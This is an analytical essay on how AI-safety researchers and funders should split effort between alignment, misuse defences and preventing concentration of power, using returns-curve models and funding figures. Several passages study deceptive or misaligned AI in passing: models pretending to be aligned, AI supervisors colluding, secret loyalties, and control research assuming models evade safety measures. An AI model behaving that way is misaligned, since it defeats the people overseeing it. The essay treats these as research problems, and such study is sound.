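Caspar Oesterheld's *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (2017) distinguishes three meanings of "neglected". It can mean that more resources would fund promising work that nobody is doing, that society cares about a problem less than you do, or that few people and little money are devoted to it. Only the first matters in itself, but the other two are easier to measure, so people tend to use those. Oesterheld argues that inferring the first from the others requires knowing the scale and shape of the returns curve. For example, fifty researchers may be enough for one problem but far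 too few for another.

MichaelStJules, a commenter, replied to Šimčikas that a careful analysis already allows for set-up costs. The 80,000 Hours framework multiplies three factors. One is neglectedness, the percentage by which one more person or dollar increases the resources devoted to a problem. Another is solvability, how much of the problem a given percentage increase would solve, so set-up costs appear as low solvability. Šimčikas agreed that this is true by definition, but said that people use the framework casually, and that for an entirely new cause the percentage increase is infinite.

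The example of 120 and 5 researchers shows how casual use can go wrong. Ten newcomers are a 200 percent increase for the neglected route and an 8.3 percent increase for the crowded one, so neglectedness favours the neglected route by 24 to 1. But each percentage increase achieves about 32 times as much on the crowded route, so the newcomers would achieve slightly more there. Someone who measured neglectedness and assumed that the two routes were equally solvable would have sent all ten to the less productive route.

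MichaelStJules also suggested measuring neglectedness for an investment of a stated size. With fifty newcomers, the neglected route still leads by 24 to 1 on neglectedness, but the crowded route's lead on solvability falls to about 11 to 1, so the neglected route wins. This is an improvement, but a bigger investment isn't always enough because, as another commenter pointed out, an S-shaped curve can stay almost flat up to an extremely large total.

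The time and money needed to start work in a new area also depend on what people can bring with them. MichaelStJules expected animal advocates to reuse their expertise when working on baitfish. Šimčikas thought they could draw on their supporters and their experience with legislation, but not their campaigns against companies, because few customers of baitfish sellers care about animal welfare. Similarly, work on the concentration of power can use alignment's donors and offices more easily than its experiments.

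Some people use S-shaped returns to defend investment in crowded areas. Feng argues that more money for solar power can do more good than money for geothermal power, even though investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025. Each investment lowers costs and encourages new storage and grid connections that help the next. But a donor needs to know what one more grant would change, and investors were going to build most of the solar farms anyway. Feng acknowledges that money for an obscure area may attract other donors, while money for a popular one probably won't.

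The philosopher William MacAskill applied the S-shaped curve to AI in an interview that Šimčikas quoted. MacAskill was perhaps just as worried about war between great powers, but thought that effective altruists should follow through on AI because they had already built the infrastructure. He also wanted people to research what the next big focus should be, and the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that undergraduates who had not yet committed themselves might look into great-power war. This is sensible advice for individuals, but students who follow it one at a time may each end up working alone at the flat start of the curve.

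### How researchers divide themselves

No planner assigns most researchers to their subjects. The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked whether a scientific community can still divide itself sensibly among approaches when each member chooses only one. In his paper *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), a group of chemists wants to know the structure of a molecule and has two methods, one more promising than the other. If they all choose the more promising method and it fails, nobody will be using the other one, which might have worked.

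Kitcher first assumes diminishing returns. The chance that a method succeeds with n people is P(1 − e^(−kn)), where P is its chance with unlimited effort and k is how quickly it responds to effort. For simplicity, the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add. Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.1, and P is 0.5 for the better method and 0.3 for the other. If everyone uses the better method, the chance of success is 43 percent. The best division puts 13 chemists on the better method and 7 on the other, which raises the chance to 51 percent.

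Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. If all 20 use the better method, each has about a 2.2 percent chance of the prize. A chemist who switched to the other method would have a 2.9 percent chance, so chemists keep switching until 16 use the better method and 4 use the other. The community then has a 50 percent chance of success, which is nearly as high as a planner could achieve and much higher than if everyone used the better method.

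This can fail when returns are S-shaped. Suppose a method reaches its full chance of success once six people work on it, and with fewer people its chance follows the S-shaped curve that Kitcher uses. If 13 people work on the better method and 7 on the other, the community has an 80 percent chance of success, and nobody who wants the prize has a reason to switch. But if all 20 start on the better method, each has a 2.5 percent chance of the prize, and anyone who switched alone would have only 2.2 percent. So everyone stays, and the community's chance remains at 50 percent. If two people switched together, each would have a 3.9 percent chance, and others would follow until the division reached 13 and 7.

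Kitcher's remedy is for laboratory directors to take their staff with them when they change methods. A safety organisation or a funder could move people in the same way. However, if a method needs the whole community to reach its full chance of success, Kitcher's curve implies that everybody should use the better method.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, makes a related argument that scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first because this encourages an efficient division of effort. The rule works well where a second success would add little. But Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, note that Strevens's model requires diminishing returns. It therefore leaves out the range in which returns increase, which is where supporters of concentration think alignment is.

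Both models also concern rival ways of reaching one goal, whereas efforts to block different routes to catastrophe are complements. A single prize for the first team to block any route would draw people to the easiest one. Each route would need its own prize, and someone would have to set its size. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) adds that rewarding only the first discoverer discourages replication, which would be a serious problem in a field that needs to know whether its safeguards work.

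The models also assume that people know what everyone else is doing. Muldoon and Weisberg tested this with a simulation of 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a hard one with equal rewards. When the scientists could see far enough to know everyone's choices, most worked on the hard project, which needed more people. When they could see only about half that far, most chose the easy project, and when they could see less than about a third as far, none chose the hard one. A public count of how many people work on each route might therefore improve how the field divides its people, at very little cost.

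Competition spreads researchers across approaches only if it outweighs the benefits of working on the same approach as others. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, simulated 1,000 scientists choosing among five approaches. Each scientist weighed personal taste against the amount of work already done on an approach. When the scientists gave existing work no weight, the five approaches stayed about equal. When they gave it some weight, one approach led for a while and then declined as older scientists died and younger ones replaced them. When they gave it at least as much weight as the strongest personal taste, everyone ended up on one approach and stayed there. As in Arthur's model of lock-in, strongly increasing returns can concentrate a field without anyone deciding to concentrate it.

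If returns are increasing, someone has to place people on a neglected route in groups. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* notes that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice, and so stresses planned training and recruitment. In the example of 120 and 5 researchers, a funder could pay for a cohort of 20 doctoral students on the neglected route. Twenty is just enough for them to do more good there than on the crowded route, provided they all start at about the same time.

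## Alignment as the route to concentrate on

People most often want to concentrate on alignment, which already gets a large share of the researchers and money in AI safety. The practical question in late 2026 is whether that share should grow.

### Where the effort goes

Three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety between 2019 and 2026, or 4.2 percent of all their accepted papers, according to a 2026 count. The share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. Interpretability accounted for 657 of the safety papers, alignment training for 457, and scalable oversight, which helps people supervise systems more capable than themselves, for 164. Together, these topics made up 55 percent of the safety papers. Only 26 papers were on policy and governance, and 3 were on biological risk.

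These figures make the other routes look more neglected than they are. Another 783 papers were on adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and safeguards, and much of this work helps stop users from getting dangerous assistance. People who work on DNA screening or emergency powers rarely publish at machine-learning conferences. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which include a lot of alignment research. Only 9 of the counted papers were on AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely from systems that may be misaligned, although several leading companies work on it. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, without judging how much each could help prevent a catastrophe.

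A headcount from September 2025 found about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical figure covers misuse as well as misalignment, and the non-technical figure covers nearly every kind of AI policy, so neither shows how many people work on each route. The headcount also leaves out university researchers who do similar work under another name, and it lists the organisation Apart Research twice.

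Estimates for the large companies vary even more. The headcount gave OpenAI 15 technical safety staff, while later reports put its safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, safety teams made up less than 5 percent of staff at each of five large developers, and less than 1 percent at one of them. But the review also estimated that more than 500 people, "in some sense", work on improving models' behaviour by repeatedly adjusting their output, mostly on the teams that prepare models for release. Including them could nearly double the number of alignment researchers.

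Counting published research instead of staff doesn't solve the problem. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* warns against comparing Google DeepMind's index of papers with the posts OpenAI and Anthropic choose to put on their websites.

Coefficient Giving's September 2026 update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants started much smaller but grew about as fast, from $30 million to $65 million and then to more than $150 million by September 2026. A single $160 million grant for Resolution, a new organisation that will expand rigorous alignment research, is about as large as all the biosecurity grants so far that year.

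Other funders' priorities are more mixed. The 2026 estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.85 billion across 13 funders, but this counts some money twice because funders also give to one another, and Manifund doesn't divide the total by route. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes resilience to biological and cyber threats, the Swiss funder Macroscopic works on preventing misuse, and the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin lists power concentration among its interests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants were more concentrated, with 86 percent for AI and 7 percent for biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Governments also fund alignment directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs an Alignment Project that has made 60 grants and raised £27 million with its partners.

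Work on concentration of power has far fewer people and far less money than alignment. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* counts a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who work on how AI could cause it, and even fewer who do so full-time. As of September 2025, the only public round of grants that 80,000 Hours knew of was worth $4 million, a fortieth of the grant to Resolution, though more money was available privately. Many more people in courts, parliaments and universities work to limit concentrated power in general, and some of their work would also make it harder to seize power with AI.

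### Positions on the returns curves

Headcounts and funding totals measure how much effort an area has received, but not how much another researcher or dollar would achieve, and nobody seems to have compared results between routes.

Alignment has clearly passed the early stage in which extra effort adds little. It has laboratories, shared software, training programmes and donors who can move quickly. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

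Estimates of how steep the curve is now are mostly guesswork. Coefficient Giving writes that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests that another good researcher would still add a lot. Another dollar may add less. The number of technical staff has grown by about 21 percent a year over the long run. If funding triples in a year and staff grow at that rate, spending per person rises to about two and a half times its previous level. Some of the money pays for computing power, which could make researchers more productive, but some pays for higher salaries to compete for the same people. Alignment could therefore have increasing returns to researchers but diminishing returns to money.

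Much of the field's growth also no longer depends on specialised donors. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the conferences had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 whose full text was available had one. The 2026 count is a lower bound because the search covered a fixed list of organisations, but it suggests that universities and companies increasingly do such work without those donors. If so, a donor's money adds to a larger body of work, which places it further along the returns curve.

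Work on biological misuse includes at least two kinds of work, each with its own returns curve. Safeguards inside AI models share tools and staff with alignment, and companies have legal and commercial reasons to pay for them. Defences outside AI, such as DNA screening, belong to biosecurity, which had its own experts and institutions long before language models. Both kinds therefore have something to build on, despite the tiny number of conference papers. Returns to screening may even be highest when the last few DNA suppliers adopt it. But no public figures show at what point returns to either kind of work start to rise or fall.

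Research on AI-enabled concentration of power does look close to its start. *New 80k problem profile*, which introduces the 80,000 Hours profile on the subject, says that even the best work covers only part of the range of possible scenarios. That fits an S-shaped curve that will soon steepen, but it also fits a curve that stays flat because nothing works. 80,000 Hours says so few people have tried anything that it is hard to tell how much can be done. It also warns that early efforts could do harm, for example by giving ambitious people ideas or setting off a scramble for power. For now it advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, unless they are especially well placed to help.

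The evidence suggests that the initial work of establishing a field has been done for alignment but mostly not for research on AI-enabled concentration of power. It doesn't show that alignment has increasing returns today. Anyone who wants to put nearly all new effort into alignment needs another argument, and the best one available is that aligned AI could help address the other dangers.

### What aligned AI could do for the other routes

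*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out, before replying to it, the argument that alignment is the only problem that needs work in advance. The argument is that many of the other dangers will arise only after people have built superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. A catastrophically misaligned superintelligence would take over, and the other dangers would no longer matter, while people could use an aligned one to solve the remaining problems.

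Aligned AI could do large amounts of research on every route, which would make alignment unlike any other route. Better DNA screening, for example, prevents some attacks but doesn't help write laws or find faults in AI systems. *AI for AI safety* suggests that aligned AI could help develop monitoring mechanisms built into chips, inspections that protect private information and are trusted by all sides, and better export controls. Forethought's *AI tools for existential security* describes forecasting systems that could warn people of dangerous technologies, and fact-checking systems that could help them agree about what is happening.

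The argument depends heavily on the order of events. A terrorist may need only a system that is good at biology, which could exist well before superintelligence. Some protections also take time to put in place, however good the advice. An AI system could draft a treaty in minutes, but governments would still have to negotiate and ratify it. Factories would still have to make the protective equipment for a pandemic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that many problems can wait but argues that others need preparation now, especially new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that AI makes possible.

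The case for concentrating on alignment also depends on whether alignment research succeeds. A reader of *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* objected that the paper assumes people can align or control superintelligence, which nobody has established. If they can't, the promised help with the other routes won't come, and the most valuable work may be persuading governments not to allow superintelligence. That work is largely legal and diplomatic, and concentrating on alignment would leave those areas under-resourced.

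Alignment research already helps the other routes in some ways that don't depend on superintelligence. An AI system with a secret loyalty behaves normally while it works for one person or group. Auditing for such a loyalty is much like auditing for aims that a system acquired by accident, so 80,000 Hours expects alignment audits to reduce the danger of both an AI takeover and a seizure of power by people. This help is more modest than handing every problem to a superintelligence, but it is available sooner and people can check whether it works.

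### Aligned systems in the wrong hands

An aligned system tries to do what its designers or users want, so it will try to help them seize power if that is what they want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, apply this point to artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI superior to people at virtually all cognitive tasks. They think such a system would be very dangerous if misaligned, but they argue that people can hardly carry out a large and deliberate plan with a system they cannot direct. Alignment would therefore remove the danger of misalignment while providing something that large-scale, deliberate misuse requires.

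Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider users and designers separately. A user can try to persuade a system to do harm, and the training that makes systems helpful and honest also makes any dangerous answer more useful. Developers train systems to refuse such requests, but determined users have often got round this training. Designers can instead retrain a system or change its internal activity directly, and a government or a company's leaders could force them to do so. If a thief steals a model, or a developer publishes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), outsiders gain much the same power as designers.

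Some of the properties that safety researchers want increase the risk of misuse. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down, which protects against mistakes in its training, but whoever controls it can also give it new goals. A system with fixed values could refuse to help with a coup, but if its developers got those values slightly wrong, they might be unable to fix them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore think that aligning a system to fixed values carries more risk of misalignment, while aligning it to follow changing instructions carries more risk of misuse. They make no claim about which kind of alignment current training methods produce.

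Fear of misalignment may also deter people from seizing power, since, as 80,000 Hours points out, someone planning to do so with AI would hesitate if the AI might turn on them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe from misalignment and, if people survive that, a 10 percent chance that a small group seizes power. The chance of avoiding both is 72 percent. If alignment research halves the risk from misalignment and leaves the risk of a power seizure unchanged, the chance rises to 81 percent. But if more reliable AI also tempts more people to try, raising the risk of a seizure to 15 percent, the chance rises only to 76.5 percent, which is half the gain. If the risk of a seizure doubles to 20 percent, the chance stays at 72 percent.

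These numbers are invented, and the argument doesn't show that alignment research does more harm than good. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see the conflict between the two dangers as a tradeoff that varies with the technique and the circumstances, not as an inescapable dilemma. For example, work on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable when users try to manipulate it, doesn't obviously help them misuse it directly. Slowing a race between developers would probably reduce both dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider good governance especially important for preventing catastrophic misuse of aligned AI, because training can't determine who gives the orders.

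The tools that aligned AI might build have the same weakness. *AI for AI safety* lists cyberattacks that could shut down dangerous AI projects as a possible means of enforcement. A group trying to disable its rivals would want the same capability. Inspections are probably safer, particularly if several countries share the results.

### How much spillover concentration needs

Let β be the share of alignment effort that also counts as effort on a second route. If β is 0.4, every ten units spent on alignment do as much for the second route as four units spent on it directly. If a planner with 20 units puts a of them into alignment, the second route gets the remaining 20 − a directly and another βa through spillover. With the S-shaped curve from the earlier worked example,

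p(x) = 0.5 + 0.4 · x² / (x² + 100)

and two independent dangers, the chance of surviving both is

p(a) · p(20 − a + βa)

The table gives the best division to the nearest unit, followed by the chance of survival under three plans.

| β | Best division (alignment / second route) | Survival with best division | Survival with even split | Survival with all on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 / 10 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.410 |
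| 0.2 | 12 / 8 | 0.521 | 0.515 | 0.455 |
| 0.4 | 15 / 5 | 0.559 | 0.535 | 0.538 |
| 0.5 | 17 / 3 | 0.580 | 0.544 | 0.574 |
| 0.7 | 20 / 0 | 0.627 | 0.558 | 0.627 |

Even moderate spillover justifies giving alignment most of the budget. Giving it everything is best only if β is above about 0.62, meaning that alignment research is nearly two thirds as useful against the second danger as research aimed directly at it. Shared tools and audits seem unlikely to be that useful against a pathogen or a coup. If anything is, it will probably be large amounts of research by aligned AI.

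Below that level, spillover can make direct work on the second route more productive. When β is 0.4 and alignment gets 15 units, the second route receives the equivalent of 6 units from spillover, which takes it past the flat start of its curve. Spending 5 units directly on it then raises its survival chance by 11.3 percentage points, compared with 8 without spillover.

The best division also changes if aligned AI may come too late to help with the second danger. Suppose there is an even chance that it will be available in time. If it is, β is 0.7, and if it isn't, β is 0. The best plan is then to put about 13 units into alignment and 7 into the second route, which gives an average survival chance of 53.3 percent, compared with 51.9 percent for putting everything into alignment. This split slightly lowers the chance of survival if aligned AI is available in time, but provides some protection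 if it isn't.

Spillover can run in both directions. Security that stops criminals from stealing a model also makes it harder for a misaligned model to escape, and a method for finding secret loyalties may reveal accidental faults. If 40 percent of the effort on each route also counts toward the other, an even split is best again, with a survival chance of 58.5 percent. Supporters of concentration therefore have to show that alignment work helps the other routes more than they help alignment. The prospect of AI labour is a good reason to think it does, and a much stronger one than shared tools.

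If alignment makes misuse easier, β is negative. At −0.2, the best plan puts about 11.5 units of effort into the second route and 8.5 into alignment. The sign of β could easily differ between kinds of alignment research. Audits and robustness probably help against misuse, while methods that only make a system follow instructions more exactly may make it easier. β also depends on the second route, and may be fairly high for safeguards inside models and close to zero for the law on emergency powers.

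Nobody seems to have estimated β. A funder could roughly estimate the part that comes from shared methods by asking misuse researchers which alignment results they have used and how much work those results saved them. The part that depends on future AI systems is harder to estimate, and the case for putting everything into alignment relies mostly on that part.

### Many techniques within one route

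The model treats alignment as one area with one returns curve, which is doubtful. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces 18 directions of safety research between 2005 and June 2026, some of which merged while others faded. If the roughly 600 technical staff counted in 2025 were spread evenly over 18 directions, each would have about 33 people. A field that looks large could therefore consist of small groups, each near the start of its own curve.

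Whether these groups help one another depends on what they assume. According to Arb Research, repeatedly adjusting a model's output relies on assumptions such as that models will not easily learn to deceive their trainers. Research on AI control assumes that early powerful systems are misaligned and trying to get round safety measures. Both groups use the same models and chips, but if models do deceive their trainers, much of what the first group has learned may be of little use, and if they don't, much of the second group's work will have been unnecessary.

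Dung and Mai looked for such common weaknesses by comparing seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI system does the rating according to written principles.
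- In weak-to-strong generalisation, which Anthropic's research agents worked on, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

Dung and Mai judge that five conditions threaten all three techniques. AI capabilities may become extreme or advance in sudden jumps. Models may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned. Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, may cause bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Judging an answer may be not much easier than producing it. A model may behave well in training but badly in new situations. The two techniques that use AI supervisors also fail if AI systems collude.

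The other four techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which might expose a system pretending to be aligned but doesn't help if the two collude. Representation engineering finds the internal activity corresponding to a concept such as honesty and changes it. It doesn't rely on judging answers, but a system that became deceptive early might fool it. These two techniques share only one of the seven weaknesses, bad generalisation, so each could make up for the other's remaining weaknesses if they are compatible. Iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one, takes a lot of human work. Scientist AI is a proposal for systems that explain and predict but pursue no goals. It avoids most of the weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary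 systems for the foreseeable future, which would discourage companies from using it.

Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning about the techniques rather than testing them, and they call their analysis exploratory. The seven techniques they considered are also only a sample of the field. But even if their result is only roughly right, making one technique much better might not make the whole route much safer.

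Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that models learn to deceive their trainers early, which would make a popular technique useless. If they don't, the technique fails 30 percent of the time with no further work, 20 percent after it has received half the budget, and 5 percent after it has received all of it. The technique has increasing returns, since the first half of the budget cuts its failure rate by 10 points and the second half by 15. Spending the whole budget on it leaves a 33.5 percent total chance of failure. Suppose also that half the budget could instead pay for a second technique, which catches half the cases of early deception and does nothing else. Splitting the budget between the two lowers the total chance of failure to 29 percent. Concentrating could not match that even if it made the first technique perfect in the absence of early deception, because the 30 percent chance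 of early deception would remain.

Economies of scale also often apply to only one technique for practical reasons. A company that improves its system for collecting human ratings can use it on every new model, but the improvement does little for Scientist AI, which would need a new way of training models from scratch. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to pursue Scientist AI because they don't face the same commercial pressure. Such a project would have to pay many of its own fixed costs, much like a new research area. Anthropic's experiment on sycophancy suggested that AI research agents may also make the field less varied.

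Some increasing returns extend across alignment research as a whole. Researchers who switched from sparse autoencoders to studying neurons kept most of their skills, and mentors and access to frontier models can serve several techniques. But many of these resources are also useful for technical work on misuse, so they are a stronger reason to have a large technical field than to devote it to alignment.

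Returns are likely to increase most within a single technique, where researchers share code, data and methods. But if everyone works on the same technique, a single weakness in it could make all their work fail. Spreading effort over several techniques reduces that risk, but gives up some of the increasing returns that were the reason to concentrate on alignment. With $160 million, an organisation such as Resolution can probably support several techniques at a useful scale. A donor who can fund only ten researchers has to choose between giving one technique a full team and giving several techniques too few people to make progress.
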